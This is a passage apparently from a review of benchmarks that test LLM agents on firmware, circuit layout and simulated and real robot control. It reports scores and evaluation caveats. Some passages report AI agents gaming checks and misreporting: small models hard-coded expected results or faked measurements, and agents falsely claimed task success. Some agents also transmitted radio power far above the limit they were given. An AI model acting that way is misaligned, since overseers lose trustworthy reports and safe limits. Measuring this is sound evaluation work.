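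On the first attempt, 87 of the 126 programs worked, 11 did not compile and 28 compiled but misbehaved. So 24% of the programs that compiled were wrong, which is close to EmbedGym's 19.9% even though a person judged these programs by looking at a physical device. On the Arduino board, 2 of the 39 programs that compiled misbehaved, compared with 15 of 39 on a board running Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. Li, Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen far fewer examples for Zephyr.

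Short notes by human experts raised the first-attempt total from 87 to 120. Notes that another Claude model wrote from memory lowered it to 84. However, the experts could see the model's failed programs for these same tasks as they wrote, along with the error messages and what the boards had done, so their notes restored some of the feedback that the one-pass design had removed. The result shows that written notes from a person's debugging experience can help a model, but it does not show how well such notes would work on tasks the experts had never seen.

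A test can read results from a single board, but a radio link depends on several devices working together. If a transmitter's timer is off by half a percent, its firmware still compiles and runs, but the receiver rejects its packets, and no single device's output shows why. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of problem with physical radios. The easiest of its four tasks was to transmit a plain carrier wave. In the hardest, a small tag had to send data by backscatter, which means switching its antenna to alter a carrier wave from another transmitter, and a commercial receiver had to accept 500 of the tag's packets.

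Six models attempted each task once with the radios attached to an ordinary coding agent and once through the LoopHIL harness. The harness provides tested commands for the equipment, expert notes, and measurements such as signal frequency and strength. It also runs a fixed series of checks that stops at the first failure and identifies the device at fault. The models completed 19 of 24 runs (79%) with the harness and 13 (54%) without it. On the hardest task, they completed five of six runs with the harness and one without it. There were few runs, but all six differences between the two conditions favoured the harness.

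The improvement came from the harness as a whole, since the agents had access to the hardware in both conditions. It is unclear from the study how much was due to the measurements and how much to the notes and commands. On the hardest task, for example, ready-made tools saved the agents from configuring the commercial receiver themselves. A later test with a logic analyser, which records a pin's voltage changes over time, suggests that the way tools are packaged matters. Every agent in the harness used the analyser, but only two of the six agents without the harness recorded anything with it.

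Shah and colleagues used an independent check that decoded the recorded signals and compared the agents' reports with what the hardware had done. Seven reports without the harness and four with it met the required numbers but had no support in the measurements. Grading based on the reports alone would have counted all of them as successes. They all came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which sometimes wrote the expected result into the code or generated the "measurement" in software.

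Agents could also succeed at the task while operating unsafely. Without the harness, some agents transmitted the carrier at up to about 19 decibels above the requested level, roughly 80 times the requested power. The harness prevented this with a limit in its own code.

Another variant asked agents to reduce the tag's power consumption after the link worked. Most agents that measured power consumption reduced it, by 19% to 96%. But with the harness, agents completed the hardest task in only one run of six, down from five. The extra work used up time, and each change risked shifting the tag's timing. The harness's checks allowed larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did, so a change could pass the checks and still break the link.

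### When the output changes the next input

EmbedGym's hidden scripts supply the same inputs whatever the firmware does, whereas in a real tank, a pump left running changes the next level reading. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) presents five tasks in which the firmware's actions affect its later sensor readings. An emulated ESP32 chip runs the agent's firmware, while a simulator calculates how a tank, heating chamber or pressure vessel responds. The control logic resembles that of industrial controllers on a small scale.

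In the easiest task, the firmware must switch a pump on when the tank level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80. Between those levels, the pump stays as it was. At a level of 50, the pump should be off if the tank is draining from 85 and on if it is filling from 28. The firmware must also switch the pump off if the readings become garbled or stop for more than a second. An agent that tests only levels of 25 and 85 will see correct results, but may have missed the rules for intermediate levels and for garbled or missing readings.

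Two OpenAI models and five Qwen models, all small enough to run on one graphics card, attempted each task three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 420 runs. In the main condition, the models had to write their own tests and could submit only once. The table also gives results for the other three conditions, in which the models had to submit without testing, could resubmit after a pass-or-fail verdict, or could resubmit after a detailed error report.

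| Model | No testing | Own tests | Pass-or-fail verdicts | Detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| All seven models | 37 of 105 | 39 of 105 | 48 of 105 | 56 of 105 |

The agents' own tests added only two passes in 105, a much smaller gain than active testing produced in EmbedGym. One plausible reason is that EmbedGym's agents could change an input with one ready-made command, while these agents had to build more of their tests themselves and often built incomplete ones. The models also differed, and several of the Qwen models could barely do the tasks. The larger gains from verdicts and error reports are partly due to the chance to submit again.

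García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that with 15 runs per model and condition, their design can reliably detect only differences of roughly 45 points or more, so the order of neighbouring models means little. But in the main condition, only GPT-5.4 passed the hardest task, in two of three attempts. The firmware for this task had to filter a liquid until three readings were clear, let it settle for at least 400 milliseconds, drain it, and start again if something disturbed the process.

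The design leaves out the electronics that EmbedGym covers. Sensor readings arrive as lines of text such as "SENSE LEVEL 25", and the firmware answers with lines such as "ACT PUMP ON". A program can therefore pass without setting any sensor register correctly.

### From a working device to a moving robot

These results are good evidence that current agents can make a known, well-documented device work, particularly when they can test it. They are weaker evidence that agents can connect to an unfamiliar machine, a task that one of the robot dog teams spent its morning on. EmbedGym and IoT-SkillsBench specify the chip, the software kit and every pin in the task, so the agent doesn't have to discover these details.

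A working device needs a circuit as well as firmware. *PCEval* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026) tested whether 13 models could lay out circuits on a simulated breadboard, a plastic board whose rows of holes connect parts without solder. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a correct list of connections in 66% of attempts but a buildable layout in only 45%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 66% and 14%. Typical faults included putting two wires in the same hole. Both models date from early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. Firmware tests that supply the wiring would not show whether newer models still have this weakness.

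The biggest omission in these tests is the body that the device moves. EmbedGym simulates chips, circuits and radio links, but not wheels that slip, grippers that touch a cup or rooms with unexpected furniture. In the tasks of García-Carrasco and colleagues, the surroundings respond, but they are represented by a few numbers that follow fixed rules.

A hidden script in EmbedGym's style would test the firmware of the wheeled robot that must stop half a metre from a wall. It would supply a series of falling distance readings and check that the motor signal switches off when the reading reaches 0.85 m. Correct firmware would pass, but the physical robot would still stop too close to the wall on a polished floor.

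## Simulated robots: how much of the work the supplied functions do

A physics simulator adds the moving body that the firmware tests leave out, but it also makes scores harder to interpret, because someone has to decide which functions the agent's program may call. If the wheeled robot came with a function that stops it half a metre from any wall, a one-line program would pass the test, and the score would mostly reflect the work of whoever wrote that function.

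Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for robot arms in *CaP-X*. Many earlier systems that followed Code as Policies had very specific primitives, such as a function that stacks a list of objects in order, so nobody could tell how much of a good score was due to the model. The team built CaP-Gym, which connects 187 simulated tasks from three existing collections to a common set of primitives that also work on real robots. The agent writes a Python program, and CaP-Gym runs it to the end before the agent can react.

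The CaP-Bench benchmark uses seven of these tasks. In five of them, a single arm lifts a cube, stacks two cubes, restacks them, wipes up a spill or inserts a peg. In the other two, a pair of arms lifts an object together or passes it from one arm to the other. The benchmark has eight tiers, which differ in what the agent is given.

| Tier | Functions | Where object positions come from | Feedback |
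|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact simulator state | None, one program |
| S2 | High-level | Camera and vision models | None, one program |
| S3 | Low-level, with usage examples | Camera and vision models | None, one program |
| S4 | Low-level, with signatures and documentation only | Camera and vision models | None, one program |
| M1 | High-level | Camera and vision models | Printed output and error messages |
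| M2 | High-level | Camera and vision models | The same, plus camera images |
| M3 | High-level | Camera and vision models | The same as M1, plus a written account of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with usage examples | Camera and vision models | The same as M3 |

A signature gives a function's name, inputs and outputs. S1 relies on privileged information, and Fu and colleagues included it to separate planning mistakes from vision mistakes. In the M tiers, the agent can write more programs after seeing the feedback, but the scene does not reset during a trial.

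### One cube on another, with many functions and with few

Suppose the robot has to put a red cube on a green one. With the high-level functions, the whole program can be this short:

```python
green, _, green_size = get_object_pose("green cube", return_bbox_extent=True)
_, _, red_size = get_object_pose("red cube", return_bbox_extent=True)
hand, turn = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")

open_gripper()
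goto_pose(hand, turn, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()

green[2] += (red_size[2] + green_size[2]) / 2
goto_pose(green, turn, z_approach=0.1)
open_gripper()
```

The supplied functions locate both cubes, choose a grasp and move the hand, approaching each target from 10 cm above. The agent only has to call them in the right order and calculate how high to place the red cube. Its center must be above the green cube's center by half the sum of the two cubes' heights.

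At the low-level tiers, `get_object_pose` does not exist. The agent needs something like the following to replace it for the green cube alone:

```python
import numpy as np

cam = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(cam["images"]["rgb"], "green cube")
mask = max(masks, key=lambda m: m["score"])["mask"]
v, u = np.where(mask)                       # pixel rows and columns
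z = cam["images"]["depth"][v, u, 0]         # depth in metres
K, T = cam["intrinsics"], cam["pose_mat"]
x = (u - K[0, 2]) * z / K[0, 0]
y = (v - K[1, 2]) * z / K[1, 1]
green = (T @ np.stack([x, y, z, np.ones_like(z)]))[:3].mean(axis=1)
```

SAM 3, a vision model, marks the pixels that belong to the cube. The two lines for `x` and `y` turn each pixel into a position relative to the camera. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the image centre is at column 320, a pixel in column 440 with a depth of 1 m lies (440 − 320) × 1 / 600 = 0.2 m to the right of the camera's axis. The matrix `T` then converts these positions into positions in the room. Their average is still slightly off the cube's centre, because the camera captures only the cube's near faces.

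The agent must also replace the other high-level calls. The grasp planner returns hand positions relative to the camera, which the program has to convert in the same way. An inverse kinematics routine then turns each position into seven joint angles. The program also has to add its own safe points above each cube. A program that skips a conversion still runs, but the arm reaches for the wrong place. When Fu and colleagues set up a physical robot, they supplied the conversion functions because models almost always wrote their own and sometimes got them wrong.

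Low-level functions also allow programs that the high-level ones rule out. In the spill task, one program prompted a vision model to point at the brown spill. If that failed, it searched for a "stain", and then for brown liquid. An agent cannot add such fallbacks when it is given a fixed function for locating objects.

### How 12 models did without feedback

Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 trials per task at each tier. The average success rate rose at every step from S4 to S1. Crashes explain only part of the difference, so many low-level programs ran but failed the task.

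The project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, reports that the best models score just over 30% on average, 56 points below programs written by people. High-level functions helped every model, but they helped weaker models most because those models often could not write working low-level code. A benchmark that supplies high-level functions therefore makes models look more alike than they are.

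The human programs averaged 88.5%. Seven members of the team, each with at least two years of experience in robot programming, wrote them using the same functions as the models. Programs for lifting or stacking a cube took a few hours to write. Those for peg insertion and the two-armed handover took two to three weeks each, partly because the underlying tools changed along the way. The team could run their programs, read the errors and try again, while the models had to submit a program without seeing it run. The 56-point gap therefore reflects differences in both skill and opportunity to debug, and the single-turn tiers cannot separate the two.

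The human results also show how much the supplied functions limit a program. Even the experts' stacking program worked in only 73% of simulated trials. Weeks of debugging can remove mistakes in the logic, but a script that runs once cannot recover when the grasp planner picks a poor grip.

All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so 30% is a poor estimate of what current models can do. The study also doesn't show whether stronger models' performance drops as much without the high-level functions.

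### Several turns, and words instead of images

With M1, agents could read their program's output and continue from wherever the robot had stopped, which improved most models' success rates. Successful agents often printed the positions they had estimated, or checked that one cube was now higher than the other. This gave them some evidence of the outcome without a picture.

Adding the camera image at M2 made results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely learn to reason jointly about code and images of physical work. M3 replaced the image with text from a separate model, describing the scene at the start and the changes after each program. The agents did much better with these descriptions than with the feedback at M1 or M2.

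The comparison does not prove that words are a better medium than images, because the extra model also assessed whether the task was complete. In one trial on a physical robot, the blue cube had to go on top of the yellow one but was underneath it. The describing model's output identified the error and listed the cubes to move, in order. M3 therefore gave the coding agent a second assessment of its work and sometimes a plan. The describing model was always Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest of the 12 models tested, so weaker coding models also benefited from its vision. A fairer test would have each model describe the images for itself.

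Feedback could make up for missing functions. With low-level functions, several turns and written descriptions (M4), Gemini 3 Pro beat its single-turn result with high-level functions and could match its result at M3. Feedback also made trials longer. On cube stacking, the average trial took 20 seconds at S2, 61 seconds at M1 and 114 seconds at M3.

### CaP-Agent0 and its borrowed experience

Fu and colleagues combined what had worked into an agent called CaP-Agent0. It uses M4's low-level functions and written descriptions. At each turn it collects nine candidate programs, either all from Gemini 3 Pro or three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model call then merges them into one. The agent also has a library of nine helper functions, mostly for the geometry in the cube example.

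| Task | Success with three models writing candidates |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100% |
| Stack two cubes | 98% |
| Lift a cube | 97% |
| Restack cubes | 89% |
| Lift an object with two arms | 74% |
| Hand an object over | 20% |
| Insert a peg | 0% |

The average is 68%. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. However, the agent could look at the result and try again, while the human script ran once. This probably explains much of the difference in stacking, where the agent reached 98% and the experts' program 73%. Fu and colleagues present the comparison as one between a finished script and an agent that can recover while it works.

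CaP-Agent0 is called "training-free" because nobody changed the models' weights. But Gemini 3 Pro distilled its helper functions from successful programs that all 12 models had written for the same seven tasks. The helpers are general, and an engineer would reuse them too, but they gave the agent the benefit of earlier experience with the tasks. They also restore functions that the low-level tiers had removed, which raises the level of abstraction again, although this time models wrote the functions.

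LIBERO-PRO, one of the collections in CaP-Gym, is a better test of new tasks. It changes familiar kitchen and table scenes by swapping the positions of objects or naming a different object in the instruction. Over 30 tasks, CaP-Agent0 averaged 18%, compared with 13% for π0.5, the best of three vision-language-action models. π0.5 did better when objects had swapped places, with 25% against 20%, but scored about 1% when the instruction had changed, compared with 16% for CaP-Agent0. A program that searches for whatever object the instruction names can adapt to a new name more easily than a network trained on a fixed set of instructions.

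The supplied functions also caused failures here. When asked for the can of alphabet soup, SAM 3 often picked out the tomato sauce. The grasp planner often proposed slanted grips, and without a motion planner that avoids collisions, the arm knocked over neighbouring objects. A better agent could work around some of these faults, but a better vision model might raise the score with no change to the agent. Feedback also affects the score. Li and colleagues report in their survey that ASPIRE, a later system, went from 14% to 62% on LIBERO-PRO after its developers added a skill library and an engine that records each call and reruns repaired programs.

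### Training a small model on the outcome

In a separate experiment called CaP-RL, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that succeeded in the simulator. They trained it for 50 rounds per task with the exact positions of S1, so that vision errors would not lower a correct program's reward. They then tested it with camera-based perception, and finally on a physical Franka arm.

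| | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack two cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Before training, a typical stacking program moved the hand above the green cube and opened the gripper without first picking up the red one. After training, the model wrote the steps in the right order and calculated the height from the cubes' sizes.

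The transfer to the real arm worked because the model had only learned which functions to call and in what order, while the functions handled the cameras and joints both in simulation and on the real arm. Stacking worked more often on the real arm than in simulation, for both the human-written program and the model's. The size of that difference is uncertain, because a 76% success rate in 25 real trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 91%. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to use well-made functions, but it doesn't show whether such a model could write them.

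CaP-Agent0 also ran on real robots, where it found a lime hidden under one of three cups and pressed a lift button, among other tasks. These were demonstrations without success rates.

### Leaving the seeing to the agent

Even the low-level tiers of CaP-Bench provide a depth camera, a model that outlines named objects and a planner that proposes grasps. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides none of these. Its agents control a simulated two-armed robot from ordinary colour images. To locate an object, an agent picks out points in the images, and a geometry tool calculates the object's position from those points and the agent's assumptions. If the agent has marked two different corners of a box as the same corner, the tool returns a wrong position without reporting an error. The agent then has to decide where and how to grip the object.

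The interface still plans the arm's motion and solves the inverse kinematics. In this respect it gives more help than the low-level tiers of CaP-Bench, where the program itself converts hand positions into joint angles. The two benchmarks therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of abstraction.

The benchmark has 25 tasks, including handovers, stacking and tool use. Nine combinations of model and harness attempted each task three times, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded. A hidden judge checked the physical outcome, and the agent never saw the verdict. Before stopping, the agent had to state whether it had succeeded, so Lyu and colleagues could score the accuracy of that statement separately from the task result.

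| Model and harness | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Claims of success that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 55 of 75 (73%) | 22 of 25 | 54 of 57 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 37 of 75 (49%) | 19 of 25 | 36 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 of 75 (45%) | 14 of 25 | 30 of 41 |

The other six combinations, all in the shared harness, reached between 3% and 20%. The last column, calculated from counts that Lyu and colleagues report, matters to anyone who would leave a robot unsupervised. When GPT-6 Astra announced success, it was wrong about one time in 20. Opus 5 was wrong about one time in four in either harness. Agents made no claim when they ran out of time or calls, which happened in 18 of the 41 failures under Claude Code.

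Lyu and colleagues also tried to identify the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. In 280 of the 491 failures, the records did not confirm that the hand had reached the right place. This was the usual problem for the weaker systems, but it accounted for only 8 of GPT-6 Astra's 20 failures. The other 12 came later, when the robot failed to grasp the object, dropped it or put it down wrongly. Better models seem to have fixed much of the problem of locating objects, leaving handling them as the larger problem.

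GPT-6 Astra ran only in Codex, so its lead over Opus 5 can't be attributed to the model alone. The two Opus 5 rows suggest how much a harness can matter. They differ by only three successful attempts, but by five tasks solved at least once. Each task also had a single fixed scene, with objects always starting in the same places. Solving 22 of 25 tasks therefore means solving 22 particular scenes at least once, and the same agent might fail if the objects started elsewhere.

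### Robots that balance, drive and fly

Tabletop arms have the advantage that little happens while the agent thinks. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects a wider set of 84 simulated tasks from 20 earlier projects, adding walking, driving and flying to work with arms. Each task keeps the controllers of the project it came from, and the robots don't share a common interface. For each task, the paper documents what the agent can observe, which commands it can give and what the controllers do for it.

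In RobotWorld, agents can always control the robot directly, and some tasks also have an optional mode in which code controls it. This mode is off by default, so a score can come from direct control even when the agent wrote plenty of code. Agents wrote programs to outline objects, work out the camera's geometry and calculate forces, all in a separate workspace while the simulation was paused.

Even with these calculations, the agents often failed to finish the task. Yang and colleagues describe robots that reached the requested position after losing the object, and robots that regained their balance too late. Some agents stopped because they wrongly judged the task complete. GPT-6 Astra did better at positioning and contact, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better at balance and timing. But each model has only one result per task, and Yang and colleagues treat their explanation of this difference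 as exploratory. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer calls in seven of the eight tasks that both models solved, but its robot took fewer steps in only six.

Controllers matter even more when a robot can fall over. Anthropic tested models up to Claude Mythos Preview and found that none could control a humanoid robot without a pretrained policy. Steering such a policy through a room shows that a model can choose a route, but not that it can keep the robot on its feet. An overall score for "humanoid control" would hide this difference.

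### Which of these scores can be compared

The safest comparisons change one thing at a time. CaP-Bench supports claims about the effect of supplied functions, because the same models attempt the same tasks with more or less help. CodeActionBench runs seven models in the same harness, so it supports a ranking of those models in that harness. Opus 5 succeeded in 49% of attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash came second with 20%.

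Percentages from different benchmarks are much harder to compare, even when they look alike. CaP-Agent0 averaged 68%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 73% on CodeActionBench. The five-point difference does not measure progress from the 2025 models behind CaP-Agent0 to GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, because the two systems worked under different conditions. CaP-Agent0 had depth images, ready-made object outlines, a grasp planner, nine candidate programs per turn and a library distilled from the test tasks. GPT-6 Astra had colour images and had to find everything itself.

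In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher still, completing 85.8% of 500 simulated tasks for one- and two-armed robots. The tasks, step limits and robots differ as well as the model, so the higher score doesn't show how much better the newer model is. Running both models on one of the benchmarks, with the same functions and harness, would show that. Access to the simulator can also change a score. In one setting of their exam, Wang and colleagues give agents full access, and they regard this setting as an approximate upper bound. They give agents much less access in settings meant to resemble a real robot.

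The three benchmarks supply different functions, and the agents' failures are easier to compare than their scores. In all three, the agents had trouble with what happens after the gripper touches something. CaP-Agent0 stacked cubes almost perfectly but never inserted a peg. On CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra usually got the hand to the right place, and more of its attempts failed at gripping and placing objects than at finding them. In RobotWorld, the agents reached commanded positions without the object.

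## Simulated robots: limited sensing, no resets and a running clock

When a gripper misses a cup, the agent may have misjudged where the cup was, or it may only have needed another try. A benchmark with one fixed set of conditions does little to distinguish these explanations. The Embodied First Exam, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, runs the same task under different conditions. It varies what the agent can observe, whether it can start over, and whether the simulation pauses while the agent computes its next action. CaP-Bench, from Fu and colleagues, instead varies the functions that a program may call.

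The exam has 1,156 tasks for 47 robots, including single arms, humanoids, drones and a wheeled car. The tasks form 35 suites, each a set of related tasks on one simulator. Wang and colleagues adapted 26 suites from existing benchmarks and built the other nine because the existing benchmarks had few tasks for some robots and skills. In the new suites, robots untie knots, assemble IKEA furniture, turn the pages of a book and play badminton. One new suite imitates the sim-to-real gap by having the agent tune a controller in one simulator and then use it in another, where the physics differ in ways the agent doesn't know.

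### The same task with more or less access

In the Privileged setting, the simulator runs inside the agent's workspace. The agent can read the exact position of every object and reset the scene as often as it likes. For most tasks, it submits a recording of low-level robot commands. The judge replays only those commands in a fresh copy of the scene, so the agent gains nothing by moving an object directly in its own simulator.

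In the Standard setting, the agent can reach the simulator only through an interface like a real robot's. It receives camera images, depth measurements and joint readings, and it sends short sequences of commands. The simulation pauses between requests. Nine suites allow between 3 and 50 resets, and the others allow none. The judge grades the attempt as it happens.

The Realtime setting gives the same access as Standard, but the simulation keeps running. If the agent sends no new commands, the robot holds its last commanded position. Some simulators can't run at real speed, so they run at a fixed fraction of it, such as half, which gives the agent extra time. Only tasks in which timing matters have a Realtime version.

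Every version of a task has the same starting scene, success rule and time limit. Tasks differ so much in difficulty that comparing Privileged results on some tasks with Standard results on others would reveal little. When the same agent attempts the same task in both settings, any difference in results comes from access and chance.

In one task, a humanoid robot has to dribble a ball through a slalom. With full access, Gemini 4 Argon saved the simulator's state, tried candidate kicks in eight parallel processes and passed all 13 checkpoints. In the Standard setting, it estimated the positions of the robot and the ball from a fixed camera, with a sideways error of about 9 cm. In its best episode, the robot passed four poles before time ran out.

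### Results on 456 hard tasks

Wang and colleagues report results on a core set of 456 tasks. They left out tasks they judged easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna solved in a trial run, so the scores are lower than they would be on the whole exam. GPT-6 Luna belongs to the same model family as GPT-6 Astra, the leading model, so the screening may have reduced GPT-6 Astra's lead by removing tasks it would have solved.

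All 456 core tasks have a Standard test, 391 also have a Privileged test and 54 have a Realtime test. Eight agents each attempted every test once.

| Model and harness | Standard (456) | Privileged (391) | Realtime (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 153 (34%) | 303 (77%) | 17 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 114 (25%) | 232 (59%) | 4 (7%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity CLI | 110 (24%) | 167 (43%) | 5 (9%) |
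| Kimi 3.1 Pro, Claude Code | 46 (10%) | 147 (38%) | 4 (7%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Antigravity CLI | 29 (6%) | 93 (24%) | 1 (2%) |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Claude Code | 17 (4%) | 37 (9%) | 1 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 14 (3%) | 66 (17%) | 1 (2%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, Claude Code | 11 (2%) | 38 (10%) | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra led, but its average Standard attempt cost 27 dollars at list prices, about four times as much as one by Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, a single pass through the Standard tests costs more than 12,000 dollars.

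Gemini 4 Argon submitted no answer in 134 of its failed Privileged attempts, and in 79 of those a content filter had stopped the session. Its Privileged score therefore partly reflects factors other than robotics ability.

The table below pairs GPT-6 Astra's results on the 391 tasks that have both a Privileged and a Standard test.

| | Solved in Standard | Failed in Standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
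| Solved in Privileged | 112 | 191 | 303 |
| Failed in Privileged | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 116 | 275 | 391 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 303 tasks with full access. In the Standard setting, which lacks that access, it solved 112 of those tasks and 4 others, for a total of 116 of 391 (30%). It therefore solved 191 tasks only with full access and 4 only in the Standard setting. If access made no difference, those two numbers would be about equal, so the effect is real even with one attempt per test.

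GPT-6 Astra's Standard score is 34% in the main table because that figure includes 65 tasks without a Privileged test, most of them from the exam's safety suite. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of those 65.

The Privileged score is a generous upper bound on what an agent could do in the Standard setting. A recording of commands only has to work in one frozen scene, and it may fail if a cup starts a few centimetres to the left. The 77% therefore measures how often GPT-6 Astra could find a motion that solves a scene, given time to search.

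### What exact positions and resets are worth

The Privileged setting adds several kinds of access at once. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra through the Standard interface with one or both of two additions. The first was a query that returns the position, size and speed of every object. The second was unlimited resets and the ability to save and restore the simulator's state.

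| GPT-6 Astra in Codex, 391 tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard interface | 28% |
| With exact object state | 45% |
| With unlimited resets and saved states | 53% |
| With both | 68% |
| Privileged setting | 77% |

The baseline here is 28% rather than 30% because these runs use each task's default test, which for 50 of the 391 tasks is the harder Realtime test. The difference is about six tasks. That fits the results on the 54 tasks with both tests, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 in the Standard setting and 17 in Realtime.

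Access to exact state added 17 points and resets added 25. Together they added 40, almost the sum of the separate gains, so they seem to solve mostly different problems. Those 40 points close about four fifths of the gap between 28% and 77%. The rest may come from abilities that only the Privileged setting offers, such as advancing the physics one step at a time or calling ready-made planning functions. Agents in that setting could also read the simulator's code. In a calligraphy task, GPT-6 Astra read how the simulated brush draws a stroke, wrote a program that reproduced it, and submitted a correct character after four minutes.

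The gain from resets depends heavily on saved states. The agent solved 206 tasks in that run. It needed only one episode for 14% of them, but for 66% it succeeded after going back to a saved state, which let it retry a difficult step without repeating the earlier ones. With a physical robot, a person can put a ball back in place, but can hardly return a rope to halfway through a hole with both grippers exactly where they were. Resets without saved states would probably add less than 25 points.

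In most suites, the interface also signals success and ends the episode. With unlimited resets, an agent can keep trying until it gets that signal, which gives it something close to the ready-made test suite that Li and colleagues describe in ordinary software. Hiding the signal when resets were scarce did not hurt GPT-6 Astra, which had a 31% success rate without it. But Wang and colleagues did not test this with unlimited resets, where hiding the signal would matter most.

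All of these results come from simulation. Outside the exam, Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 play a buzz-wire game with a physical arm, guiding a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. Each agent had eight trials in a row. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, while Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 35% to 62.5%. The improvement fits with repeated attempts helping on real hardware too, but with only one sequence of trials per agent, it could also be chance.

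### Why precise steps need another try

Resets and exact positions helped with different kinds of steps. Wang and colleagues call a step precise if it needs a tight fit, a particular position or path, or contact with a moving object. A step is coarse if it only requires gripping an object, getting it into a container or region, or opening a door. In the Privileged setting, agents failed at 22% of the steps they reached, whether precise or coarse. In the Standard setting, they failed at 56% of the precise steps and 38% of the coarse ones. The gap between precise and coarse steps is smaller among steps that the same agent reached in both settings, where failure rates were 25 percentage points higher in the Standard setting for precise steps and 15 points higher for coarse ones.

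GPT-6 Astra retried Standard tests it had failed, and the next table shows the share it solved in later runs. Retrying alone would turn some failures into successes. The run that hides the success announcement changes little else, so it gives a rough estimate of how many.

| Later run | Failed at a precise step (91 tests) | Failed at a coarse step (97 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Success announcement hidden | 19% | 14% |
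| Exact object state | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged setting | 73% | 60% |

For coarse steps, access to the exact state more than doubled the share of failures that a second attempt would fix. For precise steps, the agent queried the exact state but solved only about two more of the 91 cases than in the near-repeat. With resets, it solved about 16 more, and 31 of the 33 successes in that run came after a reset or a return to a saved state.

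A likely reason is that an agent can learn from coordinates where to put the hand but not what will happen on contact. In one task, a robot hand has to fit a fan's front guard onto the rear guard. GPT-6 Astra seated the front guard twice in the Standard setting, but each time it came off as the fingers withdrew. Even with the guard's exact coordinates, the agent would not have known how to let go without pulling it loose. It could find out by trying several ways of letting go, if it could return to the moment before release.

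Exact state can help with precise work, since adding it to resets raised the share solved from 36% to 47%. An agent that can try repeatedly may also learn more from each try if it can measure how far it missed. These results come from a single agent, and the precise and coarse failures come largely from different suites. However, leaving out any one suite does not reverse the comparisons.

### The tomato, the milk and the stage of failure

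A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far an attempt got, so Wang and colleagues had AI agents divide 427 of the core tasks into stages. Each stage is a change in the world that the task requires. For example, putting a tomato into a closed fridge has three stages: opening the door, putting the tomato in and shutting the door.

In a longer version, a two-armed robot on wheels has to carry a tomato and a carton of milk from a car into a fridge, then close both the car and the fridge. With full access, GPT-6 Astra completed every stage. In the Standard setting, Claude Opus 5.5 got the tomato into the fridge, but its robot fell over while carrying the milk through the door. The label for this attempt lists the milk stage as the failed stage and loss of balance as the visible problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped the tomato, so its label lists the tomato stage and a lost hold. If something irreversible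 happens, such as a fall, the label normally lists the stage where it happened. Otherwise, it lists the stage with the earliest mistake the agent never corrected.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the labels from videos and logs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them all. Neither could read the simulator's state, so the labels often don't distinguish a wrong estimate of an object's position from a wrong movement. GPT-6.1 Sol is also in the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which could bias comparisons between agents. The success rates don't depend on these labels, because a program checked whether each attempt passed.

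Different agents tended to fail at the same point. When two of the three leading agents failed the same Standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% expected by chance. The shared failure was often at the first stage. In one task, though, it came later. A robot must catch a thrown ball in a cup, pour it into a slot, and catch it again after it rebounds. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch, and all seven missed the second. According to Claude Opus 5.5's report, the ball can be caught only between about 1.3 and 1.6 seconds after it leaves the cup, and straightening the cup takes about 1.4 seconds.

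The difficult stage also tended to stay the same with full access, though agents got past it more often. Excluding tasks where most failures came at the first stage in both settings, the most common failure stage matched in 57% of tasks, against 9% by chance.

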